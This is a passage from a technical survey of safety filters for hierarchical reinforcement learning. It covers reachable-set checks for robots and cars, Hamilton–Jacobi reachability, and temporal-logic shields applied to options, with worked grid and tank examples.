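Srivastava and Jerath also plotted landing states in Ant Push, along with the area from which a push would block the goal. Many landing states fell in this area after 1 million steps of training, but by 5 million they clustered near the subgoal and outside the area. This is some evidence that commands ended in safer places as training went on, but the plots don't show the states the worker passed through before landing.

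### When the attainable subgoal is the dangerous one

Attainability checks do help with safety in one way, by making an endpoint check more reliable. On the grid from the previous section, the worker starts at (1,2) and the hazard is at (3,2). Suppose each command lasts two moves and the manager names (5,2). An endpoint check approves (5,2) because that cell is safe, but the worker is in the hazard when the command expires. An attainability check rejects (5,2) because it is four moves away. If the worker takes shortest routes, all the safe goals that the attainability check approves are harmless.

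These checks can also detect accidents that stop the worker from reaching its target. In Ant Fall, STAR's regions include the robot's height, which distinguishes a robot at the bottom of the chasm from one that has reached a target on the far platform. The checks don't detect a hazard that the worker enters and leaves on its way to the target, because the worker still ends up in the right place.

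If commands last three moves, the protection on the grid disappears. The cell (4,2) is safe and exactly three moves from the start, but the only three-move route to it crosses the hazard. This cell is also the nearer subgoal that would replace (5,2) under HRAC's theorem. The three-move limit also rules out the command from (1,3) to (5,3), which is safe but takes four moves.

With a limit of four moves, the worker can reach (5,2), but only through the hazard, because the safe detour takes six. A designer could fix this case by removing bad states from the map before measuring distances. The distance to (5,2) would then be six, so the check would reject it. The modified check is a some-route check with a deadline, and it has the same weakness, since it would approve (5,2) again if the limit were six moves.

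GARA's test also misses hazards along the path, even though it uses the actual worker's behaviour. Let G be the left column of the grid and G′ the right column, and let the worker walk straight across in four moves. The worker reaches G′ from all three cells of G, so GARA does not split G. A safety check would have to separate the middle cell from the other two, because only the path from the middle cell crosses the hazard.

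S3 can even favour the dangerous behaviour. If the worker always takes the straight route from (1,2), it lands on (5,2) every time and U is 0. If it instead takes the detour along the top row half the time, after four moves it is at (5,2) or (4,3) with equal probability, and U is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The manager then rates the command as worse, although the worker enters the hazard half as often.

Short commands leave fewer states unchecked and can also help learning. When Srivastava and Jerath varied command length from 5 to 100 steps in Ant Maze, 10 steps worked best, and training became unstable at 50 or more. Nearby subgoals are also easier to assess, which helps ITES, a safety method built on HRAC that judges subgoals from local observations of obstacles. But Gorbov and colleagues, who developed ITES, write that HRAC and similar methods "inherently lack safety guarantees".

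GARA's calculation could check the route if it covered every step of a command. This would require predicting the set of states the worker could be in after each step up to k, and comparing each set with the bad states. On the grid, the predicted set two moves after leaving the left column would be the three cells of column 3, which include the hazard.

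## Checking every position the worker may pass through

A forward reachable set contains every state that a system may occupy during a period, given its starting states, its controller and any disturbances. When the worker is the controller, the set covers every route the worker may take under a command. The command passes the every-route check if the set contains no bad states.

On the small grid, a filter could list all the worker's routes. A car or a drone can take infinitely many slightly different routes, so the filter needs a single shape that encloses them all. The exact shape is usually too hard to compute, so engineers use a larger one that is certain to contain it. The filter may then reject some safe subgoals, but it will not overlook a position the worker could reach.

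### Choosing a plan and allowing for error

In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) use such sets to check a robot's plans while it is still learning. The learner is the manager, and it chooses a few numbers, q, that define a short plan, rather than motor commands. For a simulated car, q consists of a speed to reach after 2 seconds and a sideways position to reach after 4. The worker is a tracking controller, a fixed formula that steers to reduce the difference between the car's state and the plan.

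The car never follows the plan exactly, so the filter needs to know both where the plan goes and how far the car may stray from it. Before training, Shao and colleagues divide the plan's duration into short intervals and compute two sets for each interval i:

- The planning set Pᵢ encloses the planned positions for every possible q.
- The error set Eᵢ encloses the robot's body and its possible tracking error, measured from the planned position.

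The planning set also records which q leads to which positions. If q is a constant speed between 0 and 5 metres per second, the plans together cover everything from 0 to 10 metres ahead after 2 seconds. If the filter used this whole range, an obstacle 8 metres ahead would rule out every plan. Fixing q at 2 metres per second leaves only the point 4 metres ahead, which is clear of the obstacle. Shao and colleagues call fixing q in this way slicing. Pᵢ(q) denotes the slice for q.

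Let p(t, q) be the planned position at time t, and body(t) the space that the robot actually fills. The error set must satisfy

body(t) ⊆ p(t, q) + Eᵢ for every t in interval i.

A plan then passes if

(Pᵢ(q) + Eᵢ) ∩ O = ∅ for every interval i and every obstacle O.

Adding two sets here means adding every point of one to every point of the other.

The sets are zonotopes, which makes the test fast enough to run while the robot moves. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, and it contains all the points

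c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with each β between −1 and 1.

To add two zonotopes, the computer adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. Choosing q fixes some of the β values, and the computer can then test for overlap by checking whether a single point lies inside an enlarged obstacle.

For example, suppose an obstacle is 1.0 metre to the side of the planned line, and the robot extends 0.3 metres to each side of its centre. If the tracking error is at most 0.5 metres, no part of the robot goes more than 0.8 metres from the line, so the plan passes with 0.2 metres to spare. If the error may be as large as 0.8 metres, the robot may reach 1.1 metres from the line, and the plan fails. A filter that left out tracking error would approve the plan in both cases.

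### Replacing an unsafe plan

When a plan fails the check, RTS samples other values of q and tries them in order of distance from the learner's proposal, closest first, until one passes. This is a form of projection, although a closer safe plan may exist between the samples. If no sample passes in time, the robot continues its previous plan.

Every plan ends with the robot braking to a standstill, and the filter checks the braking part too. This meets the second condition for a safe run, that every command must leave the system with a safe way to continue. The car's plans last 6 seconds, and the filter checks all 6, even though the learner issues a new plan every 2 seconds and the car normally switches to it before it starts braking. The filter would reject a plan that brings a robot to within 1 metre of a wall at a speed from which it needs 2 metres to stop.

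The safety theorem states that if the error sets satisfy the condition above, the robot is safe throughout training. The proof is the same kind of induction as before: the robot starts with a safe plan to stay where it is, and from then on follows either a newly verified plan or the rest of an old one. The theorem also relies on the following assumptions:

- The equations that describe the robot are accurate.
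- The obstacles don't move.
- The robot detects every obstacle within a fixed distance.

### Checking intervals instead of instants

A simpler filter would check the robot's position only at a series of instants, but it could miss an obstacle that the robot hits between checks. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres long moves at 5 metres per second and the filter checks it every half second. At the first check the robot occupies the stretch from −0.3 to 0.3 metres, and at the next the stretch from 2.2 to 2.8 metres. An obstacle between 1.0 and 1.4 metres overlaps neither stretch, although the robot would drive through it. The set of all positions the robot occupies during the half second runs from −0.3 to 2.8 metres and includes the obstacle.

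Checking every tenth of a second would catch this obstacle, because the robot would then move less than its own length between checks. These checks could still miss a corner that the robot clips briefly while turning. RTS divides the car's 6-second plan into 120 intervals of 0.05 seconds, and each planning set covers all the planned positions within its interval.

### How far to trust the error bound

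Shao and colleagues compute the planning sets with a reachability tool whose output is guaranteed to contain every plan. For tracking error, the same kind of tool gives sets too large to be useful, so they estimate the error sets by simulation. They divide the possible starting states and plan parameters into boxes, simulate the robot from every corner of each box, and take the smallest box that contains the results.

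A proof for a simple case explains why the corners might be enough. Consider a motor that moves something along a line, where the controller sets the acceleration directly and the plan requires a constant acceleration q. If the motor starts with no error in position or speed, its position error at time t is

e(t) = a(t) · q,

where a(t) depends on the controller's settings but not on q. The error is proportional to q, so it is largest at one end of q's range, and two simulations are enough to find the maximum.

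To apply this to a whole robot, Shao and colleagues assume that its actuators behave like the simple motor, and that the largest actuator error produces the largest error in the robot's position. They don't prove this for the car or the drone, whose equations are nonlinear. If the assumption is wrong, the largest error may lie inside a box. Suppose the error is 0.3 metres at the lowest commanded speed and 0.5 metres at the highest, but 0.8 metres at a speed in between, where the robot starts to sway. Sampling only the corners would give a bound of 0.5 metres, so the filter would approve the plan that passes 1.0 metre from the obstacle, and the robot could hit it.

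The simulations also record the error only at separate instants, so they can miss an error that peaks between those instants. More simulations would help, but a box with n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables.

The assumption would be harder to defend for the workers in most hierarchical reinforcement learning, because they are trained neural networks. Such a network's error may not be proportional to anything in the command, and its worst behaviour could occur anywhere in a box.

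### Results on three simulated robots

Shao and colleagues tested RTS on three tasks. A cart had to swing a pendulum upright without leaving an 8-metre track, a car had to drive 500 metres past obstacles, and a drone had to fly through a cluttered 100-metre tunnel. Over 500 test runs per task, the results were:

| Task | Method | Reached goal | Stopped safely | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | RTS | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
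| Cart | Learning without a filter | 98.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Car | RTS | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Car | Learning without a filter | 82.4% | 0% | 17.6% |
| Drone | RTS | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Drone | Learning without a filter | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For the cart, a collision means leaving the track, and the filter ignores the pendulum.

The drone's 100% collision rate is partly an effect of the reward. The drone usually lost points for as long as it flew, so the unfiltered learner learned to crash quickly, which lost the fewest points. A fairer comparison is with the older planner that RTS extends. It also checks reachable sets and never collided, but it follows waypoints from a hand-tuned route planner instead of a learned policy. The older planner reached the goal in 90.2% of the car runs and 76.2% of the drone runs, so the learned manager made the robots more capable at the same level of safety.

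Choosing and checking a plan took an average of 0.058 seconds for the car, which had 2 seconds available, and 0.22 seconds for the drone, which had 1 second. The filter's intervention rate was 3.3% for the car but 90.6% for the drone, so the drone's learned policy was evidently far from safe without it.

The simulations used the same robot equations as the error sets, so zero collisions is good evidence that the sets were large enough for those equations. The experiments didn't test a robot that differs from its model.

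### Lane changes in moving traffic

Traffic adds a second source of uncertainty, because the filter must also allow for everything other drivers may do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) presents a filter for motorway driving. The manager's three options are to change to the left lane, change to the right lane or stay in the current lane, and a motion planner works out the car's exact path. The car completes any lane change it begins, so the filter needs to check the whole manoeuvre in advance.

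The check has four steps:

1. A tool called SPOT computes the area that each nearby vehicle may occupy in each time interval. It takes account of physical limits, such as maximum acceleration, and traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway.
2. The motion planner produces a path of up to 2.7 seconds for each option and adds full braking at the end.
3. The filter compares the car's area with those of the other vehicles in every interval. If they overlap, it masks the option.
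4. If no option remains, a fail-safe cruise controller takes over and keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance.

The car never carries out the braking added in step 2. The check includes this braking to confirm that the car could still stop safely after the manoeuvre, which rules out options that leave it going too fast or too close to another vehicle. RTS uses braking differently, because the end of its previous plan is the fallback.

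To measure safe following, Krasowski and colleagues use the distance

d = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2a) + v₁ · r,

where v₁ is the speed of the vehicle behind, v₂ the speed of the one in front, a the maximum deceleration (11.5 metres per second squared) and r the reaction time (0.32 seconds). A car travelling at 30 metres per second behind one at 25 needs about 21.6 metres. If both travel at 30, it needs 9.6 metres.

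The experiments used highD, a set of real traffic recordings that drones made above German motorways. For each test, Krasowski and colleagues removed one vehicle from a recording and gave the learning agent its starting position and destination. They trained two types of neural network, a standard multilayer network and an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier inputs:

| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached goal |
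|---|---|---|
| LSTM without filter | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Multilayer network without filter | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM with filter | 0% | 87.5% |
| Multilayer network with filter | 0% | 75.4% |

The filtered agents also never violated the safe distance, although the original human drivers sometimes did. Their success rate was lower, because in dense traffic the predicted areas leave little room to drive. The collision figures exclude accidents that other vehicles caused, such as when they hit the agent's car from behind. Some of these accidents happened only because the recorded vehicles can't react to the agent's car, which wasn't in the original traffic.

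The size of the predicted areas depends on the physical limits the designer enters. If the assumed maximum acceleration is too high, the filter blocks safe manoeuvres. If it is too low, a real vehicle can leave its predicted area and the guarantee fails.

The filter also assumes perfect tracking, as Shao and colleagues point out. It covers every route that another vehicle may take but only one route for its own car, so the check is complete only if the worker follows the planned path exactly. An error set like the one in RTS would cover the car's deviations from that path.

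### Extending the lane-change filter

Wang and Althoff's later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, replaces the short list of manoeuvres with a continuous choice. The learner proposes control inputs for the next 2 seconds, and the filter finds the closest safe sequence. That sequence must avoid the predicted areas at every step and end in an "invariably safe set", a set of states from which the car can stay safe forever. Wang and Althoff compute a subset of the true set, so any mistake is again on the cautious side.

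The guarantee covers "legal safety", meaning the car is safe as long as other drivers obey traffic law. If another driver breaks a rule, the filter stops assuming that driver will obey it and predicts a larger area the driver could occupy. The filter may then find no safe sequence. If so, the car continues its previous plan and, when that runs out, switches to an emergency planner with no safety guarantee.

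When the car received random proposals in highD scenarios, it never caused a collision, but other vehicles hit it in 11.5% of the scenarios. The filter took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds within which the car needed each new plan. Wang and Althoff expect a faster implementation to reduce this time, since they built the software for quick prototyping.

### Predicting what other drivers will probably do

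An alternative is to predict what other drivers are likely to do and add a margin. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) does this for a car waiting to turn at a junction without traffic lights. The car's manager can wait or go, with a choice of three accelerations.

The filter assumes that each approaching vehicle keeps its current speed, and surrounds the predicted position with an uncertainty region that grows over time. It masks an acceleration if this region would overlap the car's own predicted region at any time step before the car clears the junction. Waiting is always allowed and is a safe fallback until the car enters the junction, but the method does not guarantee that the car can stop safely halfway across.

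The safety argument uses Chebyshev's inequality: whatever a random quantity's distribution, the probability that it is at least κ standard deviations from its average is at most 1/κ². Only deviations towards the car are dangerous, so Isele and colleagues halve this bound to 1/(2κ²), which is valid if deviations in both directions are equally likely. For m vehicles, the total risk is at most m/(2κ²).

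They also assume that drivers try to avoid a collision. In their example, the safety margin is 15 metres, the driver moves another 8 metres out of the way, and the random part of the motion has a standard deviation of 3 metres. A collision then requires a random deviation of 23 metres, or 7.7 standard deviations, and the bound is about 0.9% per vehicle. If the driver instead moved 8 metres towards the car, a deviation of 7 metres would be enough, and the bound would rise to about 9%.

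Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions in 20,000 simulated training runs, so the actual risk in that simulator was far below the bound. The simulated drivers followed standard traffic models and met the argument's requirement that drivers not be hostile. Wang and Althoff classify the method's guarantee as holding "with a certain probability", whereas their own covers all lawful behaviour.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, compute the area that the car can reach, then remove the parts where a statistical model of the surrounding traffic indicates high risk. The remaining area still has some risk because its boundary depends on predicted trajectories, and a vehicle that behaves unexpectedly can enter it.

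### Working backwards from a collision

The methods described so far start from a command and calculate where the vehicles may go. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the collision states to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable.

Let c(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the obstacle. Without disturbances, the value of a state is

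V(x) = max over all control signals of [ min over t ≥ 0 of c(x(t)) ].

V(x) is the smallest signed distance to an obstacle along the route from state x, if the system uses the best possible control. If V(x) is negative, no control can prevent a collision. When there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst ones.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, illustrates this with braking. For a robot p metres from a wall that approaches at speed v and can brake at rate b,

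V = p − v² / (2b).

The robot from the earlier example, which is 1 metre from a wall and needs 2 metres to stop, has V = 1 − 2 = −1. At 3 metres from the wall, V would be 1 and the robot could stop with 1 metre to spare.

The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the system can stay safe. A filter could require every command to end in this set, if the system has a fallback that can apply the necessary control.

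Because the formula takes the maximum over all possible controls, the set, like the some-route check, shows only that a safe way to continue exists, not that a particular worker will follow it. To test a particular worker, the designer has to replace the maximum with that worker's policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) draws the same distinction between the states that are safe under one policy and the larger set that are safe under at least one.

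Their survey also gives a formula for the reach-avoid objective under a fixed policy. Let l(s) be zero or negative exactly when s is in the target set, and let g(s) be positive exactly when s is a bad state. The policy's score is

min over t of max( l(sₜ), max over τ ≤ t of g(s_τ) ).

The score is zero or negative exactly when the policy reaches the target without entering a bad state first. On the small grid, let l be the number of moves left to the goal, and let g be 1 in the hazard and −1 elsewhere. The straight route scores 1 because it crosses the hazard before reaching the goal. The detour scores 0, so it succeeds.

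### What survives when a network learns the sets

The usual way to compute V is to store its value at every point of a grid covering the state space. With 100 points per variable, a system with 5 variables needs 10 billion values, and a drone with 12 needs 10²⁴. Derajić puts the practical limit at 5 or 6 variables.

One solution is to use the exact method only for robots simple enough to allow the calculation. Derajić describes FaSTrack, which uses it to compute the worst tracking error and then enlarges every obstacle by that amount. This would replace the sampled error bound in RTS with a calculated one.

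The other solution is to train a neural network to estimate V. Ganai and colleagues list learned estimates for systems with up to 112 state dimensions, most of them readings from a laser scanner. Derajić's dissertation presents five methods from 2025 and 2026 that let a robot estimate its safe set among obstacles it hasn't seen. In the first, a network converts a local map into a safe set, and each short plan must end in that set. In simulations and on real robots, the learned sets led to fewer collisions than planning with distances alone, especially when plans were short.

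A learned estimate doesn't inherit the guarantee of the exact calculation, because a small error near the boundary can turn an unsafe state into an apparently safe one. Most of Derajić's methods limit the damage by having the network learn only a correction r to the distance:

estimated V(x) = c(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0.

Since r can't be negative, the estimate never exceeds the distance, so even if the network performs badly, it can't classify a state inside a known obstacle as safe.

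The network can still be wrong about the states in front of the obstacle. For the robot 1 metre from the wall, the correct value of r is its braking distance, 2 metres. If the network outputs 0.8, the estimated V is 0.2, and the filter accepts a state from which a crash is certain. The filter therefore guarantees only what an endpoint check already provides, and whether the robot can stop in time depends on the network's accuracy.

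Even if V is exact, the safe set shrinks when the robot detects a new obstacle, and may no longer contain the robot's current state. Derajić therefore requires the robot to check its state again after each update or to keep an extra margin. The robot must also move slowly enough, given the range of its sensors, to avoid any obstacle that comes into view.

Derajić's most recent method, VertexCBF (2026), needs no grid, even during training. For many systems, the best way to avoid a collision is to push each control to one of its limits, such as full braking or full steering. The method searches through sequences of these extreme controls to find which states are safe, then trains the network on the results. It works for systems with up to 13 state variables. At that size there is no exact solution to compare with, so Derajić tests the learned sets by simulating the system from many starting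 states. These simulations can reveal errors but can't prove that the states between the samples are safe.

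## Temporal-logic shields over options

Reachability filters enforce rules about where a system may be. Other safety rules concern order or timing. For example, a valve might have to stay open for at least three seconds, so whether it may close depends on when it opened. Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic and enforce them with a shield.

### Four operators

The logic works with labels, which are simple statements such as "hazard" or "goal" that are true in some states and false in others. A formula is true or false of a whole sequence of labelled states. Four operators are enough here:

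- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

On the small grid, G ¬hazard means that the worker never enters the hazard (¬ means "not"), and F goal means that it eventually reaches the goal. The reach-avoid objective is (¬hazard) U goal.

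The meaning of "next" (X) depends on what counts as a step. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use the formula G(kitchen → X room) to tell a robot to visit the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen. They note that a step may be a change of labels, a move to a new cell or a fixed time interval. A robot that spends ten seconds in the kitchen and then enters the meeting room obeys the formula if steps are changes of labels, but breaks it if steps are seconds, because one second after entering the kitchen it is still there.

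Shields enforce safety specifications, which are formulas whose violations always become certain after finitely many steps. G ¬hazard (never enter the hazard) is a safety specification because entering the hazard once violates it permanently. F goal (eventually reach the goal) does not qualify, since a robot that has not arrived after an hour may still do so. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can still help with such goals by keeping the system out of states where success is impossible, such as when a drone has a flat battery far from its destination.

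### Building a shield for single actions

The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

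The construction has four steps:

1. Translate the specification into a safety automaton. This is a finite machine that reads the labels one step at a time and stores whatever the rule needs from the past. For the valve, it stores how recently the setting changed. If the rule is broken, the automaton enters an error state and stays there.
2. Write an abstract model of the environment. It can be crude, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do. For the tank, it needs only the water level and the limits on the flows.
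3. Combine the two into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in W.

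An algorithm finds W by working backwards from the error states. It marks the error states, then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form W.

In the tank example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. After the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

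Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system obeys the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

### Listing safe choices or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. This is masking, with the winning region used to determine which actions are safe. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

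In post-posed shielding, the agent can rank several actions instead of choosing one, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action. This would suit options, because the "nearest" safe option is often hard to define. Ranking can also speed up learning by letting the agent update its estimates for several actions after one step. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections learned the best path.

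A post-posed shield can protect a policy that has already finished training, but the shield has to stay in place because the policy may still propose unsafe actions and rely on the shield to correct them.

If the rule depends on the past, the manager should also receive the automaton's state as an input. Otherwise, the list of available options could differ between two visits to the same place, with nothing in the manager's input to explain the difference.

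An option's initiation set is a convenient place for a preemptive check. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), a driving manoeuvre may start only if a prediction model finds no unsafe state during the whole manoeuvre. The system repeats the prediction at every time step and ends the manoeuvre if the model then predicts an unsafe state. Ending it early helps only if some other option is still safe from that point.

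### What decision points leave out

The simplest way to use a shield for options is to treat each option as one long action. The automaton then reads only the states in which the manager makes a choice. If the full history is s₀, s₁, s₂, … and the decision points occur at times t₀ < t₁ < t₂ < …, the automaton reads

s at t₀, s at t₁, s at t₂, …

This record is a subsequence of the full history, so its states all occurred, in the same order, but others are missing. The operators behave differently as a result:

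| Formula that is true of the record | Is it true of the full history? |
|---|---|
| F goal | Yes, because the recorded visit to the goal really happened |
| G ¬hazard | Not necessarily, because the worker may have entered the hazard during an option |
| (¬hazard) U goal | The worker reached the goal, but it may have crossed the hazard first |
| A formula with X | Not necessarily, because "next" refers to the end of the option instead of the next time step |

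Changing what "next" means can make a rule stricter or looser. If every option lasts ten seconds, a rule that a valve must stay open for three steps now requires thirty seconds instead of three, which is inconvenient but safe. A rule that an alarm must get a response within three steps now allows thirty seconds, which could be dangerous.

A related problem is stuttering, in which a sequence repeats a state. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) explains that formulas without X can't distinguish two sequences that differ only in such repeats. *Events in Property Patterns* calls this property essential for keeping levels of abstraction separate. Some formulas with X are also safe to check on a shortened sequence. *LTL under reductions with weaker conditions than stutter invariance* (Paviot-Adet, Poitrenaud and colleagues, 2021) separates the effects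 of adding repeats from those of removing them. For example, adding repeats keeps the valve rule true but may make the alarm rule false.

Avoiding X doesn't solve the problem for options, because the record can leave out more than repeats. The labels on the straight route across the grid are

none, none, hazard, none, goal.

Removing repeats from this gives "none, hazard, none, goal", which still contains the violation that the decision-point record, "none, goal", misses. A decision-point record would be reliable for formulas without X if the labels changed at most once during each option, from the starting state's labels to the final state's. The hallway options in the four-rooms example meet this condition if the only labels are room names, because each option stops as soon as the agent leaves its room.

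*Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an industrial example of a violation that occurs between commands. A process starts at time 0, two work steps run from 1 to 21 and from 32 to 52, and the process ends at 55. The plan is valid in the upper-level model, but the machine may fail once the process has run for more than 50 time units, so it can enter a bad state at time 53, between the last two commands. After the first work step, the plan waits for the machine to cool, which takes 10 time units. An explicit cooling command takes only 2, so a plan that uses it can finish within the 50-unit limit.

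Panjkovic and colleagues count a plan as safe only if the machine can't be in a bad state at any point, however it carries out the commands. In their faster method, a planner proposes a plan and a verifier checks it. If the check fails, the verifier returns a sequence of events that the planner must avoid in its next attempt.

### Running the automaton along the whole route

A shield over options needs information about what may happen while each option runs. For a rule such as G ¬hazard, each option needs only one extra label, for whether any of its routes may touch the hazard. An option that goes around the hazard gets the label "no".

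Some rules need more detail than a label such as "may touch a bomb" provides. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, but the label doesn't distinguish one step on a bomb from five. Two options can also break the rule together, if the first ends with two steps on a bomb and the second begins with another. Running the rule's automaton through every state on the route and passing its final state to the next option solves both problems.

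Let s be the current state, q the automaton's state and o an option. Ends(s, q, o) is the set of all pairs (s′, q′) such that o may stop in s′ with the automaton in q′. If the automaton can enter the error state while o is running, Ends also contains an error pair, so that it covers violations even when o never stops.

The shield can then find the pairs from which the manager can stay safe:

W₀ = all pairs (s, q) in which q is not the error state

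Wᵢ₊₁ = all pairs (s, q) in Wᵢ for which some available option o has Ends(s, q, o) ⊆ Wᵢ

Each round removes the pairs from which every option could lead to an error or to a pair removed earlier. If there are finitely many pairs, some round eventually removes nothing, and the process stops. The remaining set W is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of non-error pairs in which every pair has an option that leads only to pairs in the set. The shield allows option o in (s, q) if Ends(s, q, o) ⊆ W. If waiting safely counts as an option, W is the set K from the earlier safety proof, with the automaton's state added.

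### The fixed point on the grid

Suppose the manager on the small grid has only the nine options below, and the worker takes a shortest route. Each trip is a straight line, so it has only one shortest route. The worker can wait only at the goal, (5,2).

| Option | From | To | Touches the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (1,2) | (5,2) | Yes |
| Up | (1,2) | (1,3) | No |
| Down | (1,2) | (1,1) | No |
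| Top row | (1,3) | (5,3) | No |
| Half bottom row | (1,1) | (3,1) | No |
| Climb | (3,1) | (3,3) | Yes |
| Half top row | (3,3) | (5,3) | No |
| Descend | (5,3) | (5,2) | No |
| Stay | (5,2) | (5,2) | No |

Without the last column, the shield has only the start and end of each option. No option ends in the hazard, and every decision point has at least one option, so the shield allows all nine.

With the last column, the calculation takes three rounds:

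1. It removes (3,1), because the only option there, Climb, crosses the hazard.
2. It removes (1,1), because the only option there leads to (3,1).
3. It removes nothing and stops.

The winning region contains (1,2), (1,3), (3,3), (5,3) and (5,2). At the start, the shield now blocks Straight because its route is unsafe, and Down because it leads to a dead end two options away. It allows only Up, which starts the safe route along the top row.

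A shield on single moves would not remove (3,1), because the worker could turn back. But the manager has no option for turning back. If the designer added an option from (3,1) to (1,1), the winning region would include both cells again, and the shield would allow Down. The worker could then shuttle between the two cells forever, which is safe but never reaches the goal.

### Where the option model comes from

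The designer usually supplies the model. Alshiekh and colleagues assume the abstraction already exists, and *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) notes that several other hierarchical methods also need a ready-made state abstraction.

For options, the designer has to describe the worker as well as the environment. The designer can combine a step-by-step model of the environment with the worker's policy and follow every possible route, or estimate the outcomes from recorded runs, as Ascari and colleagues do. But recorded runs contain only routes the worker has already taken, so they can't rule out others.

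The guarantee fails if the model excludes something that can happen. Suppose the tank's real inflow can reach 3 litres per second instead of 2. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 102. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, outcomes that the model excludes count as wins for the agent, so the shield doesn't guard against them. On the grid, a wrong "No" for Straight would let the worker enter the hazard.

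A model can leave out some state variables without causing a violation. Könighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the temperature around a drone, because a smaller model is easier to solve. Even a relevant variable can be left out if the model keeps every outcome that the variable's values could produce. For the robot that needs 2 metres to stop and has a subgoal 1 metre from a wall, if the model contains positions but not speeds, a correct label for the option has to include a collision because the robot may arrive too fast. The shield will then block the option even when the robot is moving slowly. If the designer bases the label only on slow runs, the shield will allow the option and a fast robot may crash.

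A correct model doesn't help if its inputs are wrong. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield that can keep a system out of states labelled "collision" still can't make a camera system classify an object correctly.

### Allowing a small risk

When no option is completely safe, a probabilistic shield can accept choices whose risk is below a threshold ε. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation within the next h steps if the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

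For an option, the calculation must include violations along the way:

risk(s, o, h) = P(violation during o within h steps) + Σ P(o ends safely in s′ after k steps) · risk(s′, h − k).

The sum covers every final state s′ and every duration k up to h. The risk of a state, risk(s′, h − k), is the lowest risk of any option available there, or zero if no steps remain. If the rule depends on the past, s must also include the automaton's state.

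The limit of h steps is necessary because even tiny risks add up. In many systems, a violation is almost certain eventually, so a shield with no time limit would have to block every choice. If every choice exceeds the threshold, Rieder and colleagues' shield allows only the safest one.

Könighofer and colleagues tested thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% on a simulated drone that delivered packages between buildings. At each step, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With a threshold of 0%, the drone took a long detour around a building. The 3% and 5% shields let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone did. With these two shields, it learned faster and earned more reward than with the 0% shield or no shield.

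Total risk can exceed the threshold that a shield applies to each choice. In another example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent must keep its total risk to at most 10% over four choices, each between a safe action and one with a 10% risk. Before each choice, the shield allows the risky action because the agent could still take the safe one every time afterwards. If it takes the risky action all four times, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

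A manager can avoid this by dividing the total risk among its commands. If a mission has 20 commands and a total limit of 1%, the mission stays within the limit if each command has at most a 0.05% risk of a violation while it runs. This is cautious, because a mission with one risky command and 19 completely safe ones might also meet the limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where every shield that guarantees the limit changes at least one safe policy.

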